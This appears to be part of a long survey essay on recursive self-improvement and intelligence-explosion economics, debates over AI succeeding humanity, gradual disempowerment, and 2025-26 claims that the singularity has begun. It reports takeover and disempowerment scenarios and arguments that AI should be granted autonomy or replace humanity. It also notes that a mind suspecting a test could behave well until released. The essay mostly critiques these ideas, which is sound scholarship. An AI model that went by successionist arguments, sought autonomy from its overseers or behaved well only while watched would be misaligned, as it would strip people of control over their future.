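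Thorstad also argued that even slightly diminishing returns would greatly slow growth over many rounds. With β = 0.9, ten doublings take 10 units of time, against 6.9 with β = 1, which is slower but not a very different outcome. With β = 0.5, they take 62. Almost everyone accepts that returns diminish, but very little follows from that until someone measures how steeply they do.

Walsh had in mind a much steeper decline, in which each generation of machines improves by half as much as the last and intelligence may never get past twice its starting level. No value of β produces such a ceiling, because intelligence eventually passes every level even when β is below zero. Walsh's case therefore needs evidence that machine intelligence is approaching some maximum, and the figures for drugs, crops and chips show only rising costs. He also mentioned the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, the co-founder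 of Microsoft, who thought that each further step in understanding natural systems such as the brain takes more specialised knowledge than the last. This is also a reason to expect progress to slow, but it does not imply a ceiling.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

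Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. This explanation doesn't work for weather forecasts. If forecasters can predict one day further ahead than they could ten years ago, they have gained one day on any sensible scale. An explosion depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up further research, not on either of these measures.

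### Limits and bottlenecks

Walsh and Thorstad both pointed out that growth has to stop somewhere. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat when engineers push too much power through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Walsh added that limits can arise from complexity as well as from physics. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and researchers have inferred from this that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit that nobody could have predicted.

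Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had just reached the upper limit of intelligence. Human brains have to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, but data centres don't have these constraints. Walsh accepted that there is no reason to think people are near the limit, but he saw little reason to think they are far below it. Physical limits guarantee that an intelligence explosion would end, but it might not end early enough to leave people in charge.

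Walsh's argument from computational complexity is more exact. The work needed to solve some problems grows so fast with their size that better hardware barely helps. Checking every possible selection from n objects takes 2^n steps, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more objects in the same time. Other problems have no general method of solution, however fast the computer is. But a machine doesn't need perfect solutions to outdo people. Perfect play at chess is still far beyond any computer, yet programs have beaten the best human players for decades. Walsh granted that AI mostly relies on good approximations, but added that even these have limits.

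Bottlenecks are the most serious of the obstacles, because they could slow an explosion long before physics did. Thorstad took an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can run s times as fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/(0.1 + 0.9/s)

With s = 100 the factor is 9.2, and with s infinite it is 10. Machines might think of a thousand experiments in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the results. They would also have to wait for mines, power stations and chip factories.

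A tenfold speed-up would still pack ten years of progress into one. Researchers also try to work around bottlenecks. If experiments are slowing them down, they look for ways to learn more from each experiment or to predict its result. Nobody can say in general whether such workarounds come quickly enough, and the answer may vary across AI research.

Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a tipping point. He argued that it is one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards, and that Copernicus and Darwin have taught people to be suspicious of theories that make them special. Chalmers had already partly conceded this by allowing that a machine well below the human level in most respects could start runaway growth if it were good at improving AI. Any tipping point would then depend on how much machines contribute to AI research, which people can at least try to measure.

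### Measuring the loop in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single equation with a diagram in which an arrow runs from one quantity to another if the first helps to produce the second. An arrow's strength is the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows.

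In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Past discoveries also directly make new ones easier or harder, as in Thorstad's pond. If the strengths of these two loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more staff or computing power. This sum is β applied to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

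METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and employs two of the nine economists, explains why they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term (METR, 2026). Some people use it for any contribution AI makes to its own development, others for faster-than-exponential growth, and others for development without human involvement. People who seem to disagree about whether it has begun may only be using different definitions.

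To apply their condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

- The return to research effort. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year, which means that training a system to a given level takes a third as much computing power. Staff and computing power for research have also roughly tripled every year, so they set this number at 1.
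- The response of capability to better algorithms. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. It rises by about 4.5 points when computing power doubles, and they assumed that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect. In the units of their model this number is 6.5.
- The response of research effort to capability. They had almost no direct evidence for this number, so they worked out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

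Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research about 15 percent more productive. They compared this threshold with the record of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is probably an exaggeration. Even that gain, compounded over 16 points, is only about 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

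The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6, so the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. It still amplifies improvements from outside the loop. A 1 percent improvement leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent and so on, and the total approaches 2.5 percent. The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

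These figures are sensitive to the estimates behind them. Other researchers have estimated that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, rather than three. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the rough estimate of 9 percent, so the condition would hold. But if AI had only doubled the productivity of Anthropic's staff, the gain per point would be about 4 percent, and the condition would fail with either estimate of algorithmic progress. METR describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

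It would also be hard to notice when the loop became strong enough. With β = 1.1 each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before, and with β = 0.9 it takes about 7 percent more. Three or four doublings of noisy data wouldn't show the difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a reproduction number, like the one used for the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later, but this can begin well before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be very fast with the number below 1 if people keep adding resources from outside, as they are now. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

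Cunningham and colleagues built the objections about bottlenecks into their models. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case, if A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training, capability might equal T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody builds more data centres. A shortage of high-quality data could limit progress in the same way. AI might also improve only some parts of the training process, which would produce a burst of progress that stops when the other parts become the bottleneck. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can become at most twice as fast.

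They also expect any acceleration to come first in work that machines can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Chalmers had made the same distinction between the ability that amplifies itself and the abilities that people care about. AI could keep getting better at making AI while medicine and housing went on much as before. If AI also earned enough money to pay for more chips and data, a further feedback loop would run through the economy, and the total needed for acceleration would be easier to reach.

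In METR's paper, Chalmers's defeaters take the form of political opposition. Local opposition stopped at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some of the forecasts the paper cites are also cautious. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance at 8 percent. METR nevertheless found no overwhelming reason to expect an acceleration to die out, and could not rule out one that was both long and rapid.

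The most important unknown is how much a more capable model adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what AI companies spend on running AI to do research, and they asked the companies to publish it. They would also like a randomised trial comparing what researchers achieve with more and less capable models.

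## The dispute over AI as humanity's successor, 2015 to 2026

By 2015 a few technology companies were spending heavily on AI, and some of the people directing that spending disagreed about whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity. The best-known quarrel was between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to machines. The psychologist Richard Ryder had coined "speciesism" in 1970, by analogy with racism, to describe the unfair treatment of animals because of their species.

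### The quarrel between Page and Musk

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), written for *The New York Times*, gives the fullest account of the quarrel between Page and Musk. It places the quarrel in July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party in California's Napa Valley. By a fire pit after dinner, Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. The reporters interviewed two people who had been at the party.

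The physicist Max Tegmark had already described the two men's disagreement in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, which Tech Policy Press quotes, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark published this years before Musk sued anyone over AI, though SuperSummary's study guide to the book notes that he is a friend of Musk's. According to Fortune (2023), Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk instead places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. In that version, Musk replied, "I f----ing like humanity, dude," which Fox Business used as a title.

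On 28 April 2026 Musk told the story in court, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. He claimed that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page allegedly answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that this was the first time Musk had told the story under oath, that it served his lawsuit, and that Page has not commented. A jury rejected the suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was about OpenAI's change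 from its original form, not what Page had said.

Page very probably did use the word, since several accounts agree on it. The evidence that he would accept human extinction is much weaker, because that detail comes from Musk. In the *Times* account, Page expects people to merge with the machines, which is different from extinction. Fortune also reports that in 2014 Page called Musk's plan to settle Mars a worthy goal because it would "back up humanity", which suggests that he cared whether humanity survived.

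Others have since publicly defended succession under their own names. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price calls this a niche position with influential believers. The believers argue that succession is inevitable, that the successors would have better lives than people do, or that the successors would be humanity's offspring. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

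### Whether anyone could stop it

Richard Sutton has made the case from inevitability more openly than anyone else of his standing in AI research. He was a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and he has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded for a Shanghai conference in July 2023, he advised people to prepare for the succession and not to fear it. He set out his reasoning in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

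1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI or people augmented by AI will inevitably take over. The first step of his argument is close to Vinge's claim that competition makes a ban useless, and it has the same weakness, because rivals can still agree on limits.

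It is doubtful that the fourth step holds among people, since the most intelligent person in a country rarely runs it. Money, law, armies and popularity all matter more. Sutton's defenders can answer that people differ little in intelligence. Where the difference is large, as it is between people and chimpanzees, the more intelligent species controls nearly everything. But the step also depends on the machines pursuing resources for themselves, and engineers might be able to build very intelligent systems that don't.

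Sutton also gives no date. His conclusion would be true even if the succession came ten thousand years from now, but a succession that distant would give nobody a reason to accept one this century.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that succession would be good. Death is inevitable too, yet doctors are right to postpone it. Sutton can fairly reply that if people can't prevent something, they should focus on how it happens. That justifies preparing for succession, but he also wants people to welcome it. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but pointed out that succession covers a wide variety of futures. The argument applies equally to a successor that looks after people and to one that kills them, so it doesn't establish how people should feel about either.

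Sutton gave Patel another reason for welcoming AI succession. He said the universe had gone from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and was now producing designed beings. People and animals reproduce without understanding how they work, he argued, whereas a designed mind could understand itself and improve on purpose. This is the kind of ladder that De Landa rejected. Today's AI also fits Sutton's description poorly, because developers train these systems and only partly understand the result.

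Sutton argued in 2023 that giving advanced AI autonomy may be desirable and even necessary (Rifat, *What is the future of AI alignment?*). He later proposed "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*). This could work as long as people have something to offer the machines. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). Some may, but companies that sell AI benefit when people don't fear it, so motives reveal little about whether the fear is justified.

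### Whether the successors would live better lives

Shiller's 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, made the most careful moral case for succession. Shiller assumed that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human faults. Evolution shaped people to survive and breed rather than for their well-being, so they age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and are cruel to one another. Artificial minds need not have these problems.

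He also assumed what he called the Future Beneficence Principle. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should do it, even if this changes who will exist. He included the last clause because of a puzzle the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it produces an entirely different set of people. If those people have lives worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Yet most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain today.

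Shiller argued that anyone who accepts this should also accept his principle. When a choice determines who will exist, "harming the future" can only mean choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one. If people have a duty to avoid the worse option, it is hard to see why they would have no reason to prefer the better one. He added that nearly every important policy does some damage in the far future, so if only damage counted, people could hardly do anything.

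He argued that land, energy and raw materials are limited, and that artificial minds could use them to live much better lives than people do. He concluded that once such minds are possible, people should engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to those minds. He called this the good and decent thing to do but left open whether anyone is obliged to do it.

Shiller ruled out force and suicide. Humanity would die out because each generation had fewer children, or because people chose to have artificial children instead, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also answered three objections:

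- Imperfection may give life depth, because nobody can achieve anything without a chance of failing. Shiller agreed, but thought it very unlikely that people happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Designers could give artificial minds whatever faults were good for them.
- Medicine might improve people instead. He answered that it is probably easier to build a new mind without a fault than to remove the fault from an old one, and that human bodies would still need food and space.
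- Humanity adds to the diversity of the world. He replied that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve the species.

In a footnote, Shiller found it about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life, since wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument went wrong earlier. Shiller wrote that sceptics could treat the paper as a refutation of its own assumptions, provided they said which one they would give up.

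The assumption about consciousness is the one most in doubt, and the case for replacement depends heavily on it. Suppose the resources for one human life, worth 60 points on some scale of well-being, could support three artificial lives worth 90 points each. Replacement then gives 270 points instead of 60. If there is only a one in ten chance that the machines feel anything, the expected total falls to 27, which is less than the human life's 60. Replacement breaks even when the chance is 60/270, or about 22 percent. Since nobody could undo a mistaken extinction, a cautious person would want a much higher chance.

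In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answers were 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. Even if the researchers are right, people would still have to distinguish machines that feel from those that only act as if they do. Shiller called it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know which machines feel. He added that this doubt does not affect the moral question, because a better theory of consciousness might one day remove the doubt.

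Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, wants people to build a "worthy successor". Tech Policy Press quotes him as defining this as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that people would gladly let it govern and decide the future of life. He explicitly requires that it be conscious, and that it be autopoietic, meaning that it keeps creating itself and developing new abilities. He doesn't want companies to race towards this, and favours international governance to prevent them from building something unworthy first.

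Neither criterion requires the successor to be kind. A conscious, ever-growing machine that wiped out everyone else would meet both. The word "gladly" in the definition is also a weak safeguard, since a persuasive enough machine could make people glad to hand over power it didn't deserve.

The astronomer Martin Rees appeared in Faggella's interview series, in an episode, *Martin Rees*, that Faggella subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". If a machine is conscious, people have to take its interests into account, but consciousness alone is not enough reason to put it in charge. Whales are probably conscious, and so are small children, but nobody thinks that either should govern a country.

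### Consent and the human prejudice

Shiller's ban on force creates a difficulty that he did not discuss. He allowed that people may have a right to natural children, and some would certainly use it. Suppose that only one person in a thousand, or about 8 million people, chose to keep having human children. If their numbers doubled every 25 years, as those of some religious communities do today, they would reach about 8 billion after 250 years. Voluntary extinction therefore requires nearly everyone in every generation to agree. Otherwise somebody has to compel the rest, or the artificial population has to take the land and energy that they would need.

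In practice, a few laboratories are deciding for eight billion people whether AI will be humanity's successor, and most of those people would presumably refuse. Defenders of succession can answer that nobody consents to the next generation either, but a new generation of people doesn't end the human species.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams had defended a preference for human beings well before the quarrel in Napa Valley, in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003. He denied that this preference resembles racism. Racists who have to justify themselves rarely stop at "he's white", because they feel the need for a further reason, and they usually claim that the other race is stupid or dangerous. "She's a human being", by contrast, is reason enough to help a stranger, and people seldom ask what is so good about being human.

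Williams also denied that people need a justification from outside human life to care about one another. Some philosophers imagine an impartial observer who adds up all the suffering and happiness in the world and judges human concerns by the total. Williams thought there was no such point of view for people to adopt. In his view, people who care about human lives are not claiming that those lives have cosmic importance, so they are not mistaken about it.

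Williams tested the idea with a story in which wise, fair-minded aliens arrive on Earth and conclude, on good evidence, that the world would be better without people. A few humans agree and take the aliens' side. Williams thought the only question left to ask these humans would be which side they were on.

Williams's critics answer that members of any group could say the same. A slave-owner might have asked an abolitionist whose side he was on. Shiller makes a version of this reply when he lists attachment to one's species alongside bias towards one's own sex or race. Williams has part of an answer, since "human being" includes everyone those other prejudices exclude. But that answer would not satisfy a conscious machine, because "human being" excludes the machine.

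Prejudice requires a victim, and people who decide not to build a conscious machine have not mistreated one. Page's charge of speciesism therefore had little force in 2015, when no one could point to a machine with interests of its own. It would have more force if conscious machines existed and people deleted or enslaved them for convenience. Even then, it would support treating the machines fairly, which doesn't require humans to disappear. *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (Spiked, 2023) presents the preference for people as a source of pride. Williams made the more modest claim that nobody needs to apologise for it.

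### Descendants with different values

Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Vinge in 1998, thinks most fear of AI is really fear of the future. In blog posts from 2023 he pointed out that descendants always end up with different values from their ancestors. Most Europeans of 1700 would have been appalled by what their descendants believe about God, kings, marriage and obedience. Even if nobody built AI, people would keep changing, and in time they would alter their own bodies and brains. On this view, someone who rejects machines because their values will drift should also reject future people. Hanson regards AI systems as descendants too, because people make them and human culture shapes them.

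Hanson is right that nobody can expect the people of the year 3000 to share today's values, but his comparison between them and machines leaves out how far values can move. Every human generation so far has had the same kind of nervous system, which has limited how much its values could change, and machines might have no such limit. The speed of change matters too. Parents spend years with their children and can argue with them, and each generation overlaps with several others. If machines went through a thousand years of cultural change in a decade, living people would have no part in most of it. Hanson could fairly reply that machines trained on human writing start out much closer to people than they do in the usual nightmare scenarios.

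Some heirs would begin as exact copies of people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson worked out what might happen if whole brain emulation arrived before other kinds of human-level AI. An emulation, which he calls an "em", could do the job of the person it was copied from.

In Hanson's scenario, ems are cheap to copy, so employers copy the best workers and wages fall to roughly the cost of running the hardware. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a biological brain. The em economy doubles every month or so, and the era lasts only a year or two, which a typical em experiences as one or two thousand years. Biological people can no longer compete for work. They live off what they own, away from the em cities, and those who own nothing depend on charity. Hanson thinks the owners would be fairly safe, much as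 pensioners today are safe from being robbed by workers, because the ems rely on the same property laws and would not want to weaken them.

Hanson's ems inherit far more from people than a newly designed machine would, including their jokes, grudges and love of music. But if a thousand people supply almost all the minds, nearly all of the other eight billion leave no copies. Those thousand would also be unrepresentative, since employers would choose people who can bear to work nearly all the time. The ems might honestly call themselves human, but most families would have no one among them. Arena Magazine rightly expects that people who survive alongside digital descendants would feel marginalised if those descendants controlled most resources.

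In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asked people to imagine that they would die naturally and everyone else would die thirty days later. Many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer or restoring a cathedral, would seem pointless, even though the people doing them would live just as long. Scheffler inferred that much of what gives a life meaning depends on others carrying on afterwards. Danaher thinks artificial offspring could provide this continuity too, perhaps more reliably than biological children. His argument supports having artificial heirs as well as human ones, but gives no reason to prefer them. It would fail if the offspring were not conscious, because no one would be left to need or value a cure for cancer.

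Even Musk compares AI to a child. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his testimony that nobody can control a "very smart child" once it has grown up, but that parents can instil honesty and integrity beforehand. Sutton told Patel much the same thing about giving AI good values. The two men disagree more about what should happen to humans than about how to shape AI. By the time he testified, Musk was running his own AI company, which the judge called ironic given the risks his lawyers wanted to discuss.

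### When a different mind would be a good successor

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, took a position between the two camps. In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), he thought people might reasonably be content to hand over the future to some machines whose goals differ from human goals. He called such a machine a good successor and asked which machines would qualify.

Christiano separated this from the question of whether a machine deserves moral concern. People may owe a machine kindness because it can suffer, even if they have no reason to think it would do anything worthwhile with a galaxy. He worried that people would confuse the two as AI systems became more sympathetic. A machine that pleads well for its freedom gives people a reason to ask about its welfare, but little evidence of what it would do with power. The distinction answers Rees's subtitle well.

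He also sketched a case in which handing over might make sense. Researchers would let minds evolve in a simulated world until those minds could create others. They would watch how the simulated minds treated their creations, and hand over only to minds that would have been generous in the researchers' position. This is roughly a bargain between civilisations that never meet, and each does better if all of them keep to it. It resembles the Meta-Golden Rule that Vinge remembered from the 1960s, except that someone checks whether the other side follows the rule. The check is the weak part, because a mind clever enough to suspect a test could behave well until it was out.

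Christiano had a practical reason for asking which machines would be good successors. If one turned out to be easier to build than a machine that people can control, humanity could build it as a fallback in an emergency. He didn't claim to know the answer, but he considered the question one of the most important in moral philosophy because so much could depend on it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked similar questions in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), written after the story about Page and Musk resurfaced. He was willing to care about a future of conscious machines that were distinct individuals with interests such as art and science. But he saw no guarantee that AI would turn out that way by default, since a single enormous system might do everything without containing any distinct individuals.

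### How people could lose control without a revolt

All these writers imagine that somebody hands over power or that the machines seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher in Prague, and five colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without either happening, even if no AI system were hostile and no single breakthrough changed everything. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over the work, that need disappears, along with much of the reason to take human wishes into account.

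They begin with the economy. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want to buy. When AI can do a job more cheaply, a firm that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't. This can happen without any manager wanting people out of the economy. Income moves from workers to the owners of machines, and a growing share of production goes to other firms and to AI systems. Markets still respond to spending, but ordinary people account for a shrinking share of it.

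Culture is changing in a similar way. Until recently, people had to write every song and political slogan, and these spread only if other people liked them enough to repeat them. An ideology that ruined its followers had trouble lasting, because it depended on them to pass it on. AI systems can now produce culture, recommend it and keep people company. Ideas could come to spread because they suit those systems, and harming people would no longer slow them much.

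The state is the last protection, and it also depends on people. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, so the government has a strong interest in keeping citizens healthy, educated and employed. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If taxes on AI firms replaced taxes on people, and machines did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, since many have had little need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway is an exception, though it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

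Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People who have lost their wages can't threaten to strike or pay for a campaign. If AI systems also write most of the news, citizens may not notice what has changed. Without votes that count, they can't tax the firms. Moravec relied on voters to keep robot firms in check, and Kulveit and his colleagues explain how those voters could lose their political power even if they can still vote.

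Kulveit and his colleagues do not think it is enough to make each AI system obedient. Even if every system faithfully served its owner, a company's AI would still advise it to automate because its competitors were automating, and a government's AI would still help the government stay in office. A critic can answer that obedient AI could also warn everybody about this trap and help them negotiate a way out. People do sometimes escape such traps by agreeing on rules, but they would need to do it while they could still enforce the rules. Kulveit's group therefore calls for regulation and international coordination, and for ways to strengthen human influence and limit that of AI.

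*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the original paper's scenario into a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable, firms use it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes an assumption shared by this chain, the original paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which is that AI keeps progressing without interruption while society weakens. The objection is reasonable, because data centres need electricity, investors and some public order, and tens of millions of people who had lost their incomes would probably disrupt all three, or vote for someone who promised to. Such a backlash might preserve people's influence, or it might come too late. The scenario is most convincing if the losses stay small enough each year that nobody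 revolts.

A machine economy could take humanity's place simply because people stopped being useful to it, even if the machines were not conscious and nobody believed in succession. That economy might reflect no values that anyone would recognise as inherited from humans.

### Why the idea spreads, and who accepts it

In his October 2025 essay "The Memetics of AI Successionism", Kulveit asked why people come to believe in succession. He argued that ideas spread when they suit the people who encounter them, whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI think it might end badly, but they also want to see themselves as good. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes this conflict by making the worst outcome seem noble. The belief can also draw on ideas that people already respect, such as evolution, parental love and the widening of moral concern to slaves, foreigners and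 animals.

This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't bear on whether the belief is true, and Kulveit did not claim that it did. The same reasoning applies to his own side, since people would find it comforting to believe that they are irreplaceable, and that belief would spread easily too. His account is more useful as a warning to anyone who finds succession attractive and also earns a living from AI.

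Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a harsher criticism in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these seven movements share members, money and ideas, and that the movements drive the attempt to build human-level AI. They trace the ideas to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. In their view, breeding a better humanity and replacing humanity with something better are forms of the same project, in which a small group decides which lives are worth having. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and that engineers should instead build tools for particular tasks.

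The charge of eugenics fits Shiller better than most. He takes the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life, and extends it from embryos to species. But Shiller rules out force, which the eugenicists used in their worst crimes, forced sterilisation and murder.

In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to earlier versions of the argument and accused Gebru and Torres of building something like a conspiracy theory from the fact that certain people know one another. The bundle does include bitter opponents, such as Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone and wants governments to stop its development, and people who would be happy to see AI take over. An idea with disreputable origins can also be right. These objections don't affect the argument about testing, which would hold without any link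 to eugenics.

Few people seem to share the successionists' hopes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI and has Musk among its advisers, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should either never be built or not be built until it is proven safe and controllable. Because the question was about safety, the poll doesn't measure how many would object to a conscious and kind successor. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is an estimate of risk and doesn't indicate whether the researchers would welcome or dread that outcome.

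Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists. It opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, saying he wants AI to be a tool that helps people flourish. Carson was speaking in September 2025 at Faggella's invitation-only symposium in New York on worthy successors. Faggella told him he was brave to come, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

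## Claims since 2023 that the singularity has begun

In 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Most heads of AI companies still spoke of the singularity as a future event, but in mid-2025 Sam Altman and Elon Musk began to say that it had started.

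### From forecast to description

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), opened *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted on his blog on 10 June 2025, with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, and remarked that so far this felt much less weird than it should. He expected AI systems in 2026 that could find new insights, and perhaps robots in 2027 that could do real-world tasks. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his forecast as several feedback loops running at once, in which AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI.

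Altman was more careful in the rest of the essay than in its opening. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code without human help.

Altman's event horizon metaphor also makes his claim hard to test. According to physicists, someone who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing its event horizon. That fits Altman's remark that life still seems normal, but it also means that normal life could never be evidence against his claim. Yudkowsky, who used "event horizon" for one of his three schools, meant a boundary beyond which nobody can predict anything, yet Altman went on to predict the next two years.

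Kahn (2025) wrote in *Past the event horizon?* that the claim was "hotly debated on social media", and thought that new research supported it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected mainly to the word "gentle". He thanked Altman for publishing his views, but thought the essay was meant to reassure people about a change that would go badly by default.

Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X on 4 January 2026. Three days later, LaPresse (2026) reported that he had repeated the claim on the Moonshots podcast, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. He called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". He was more modest on 31 January, when he called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

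Other executives made weaker claims in similar words. Shivam reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said on 23 March that human-level AI had in effect arrived. On 20 May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and compared the progress of AI agents to a dress rehearsal.

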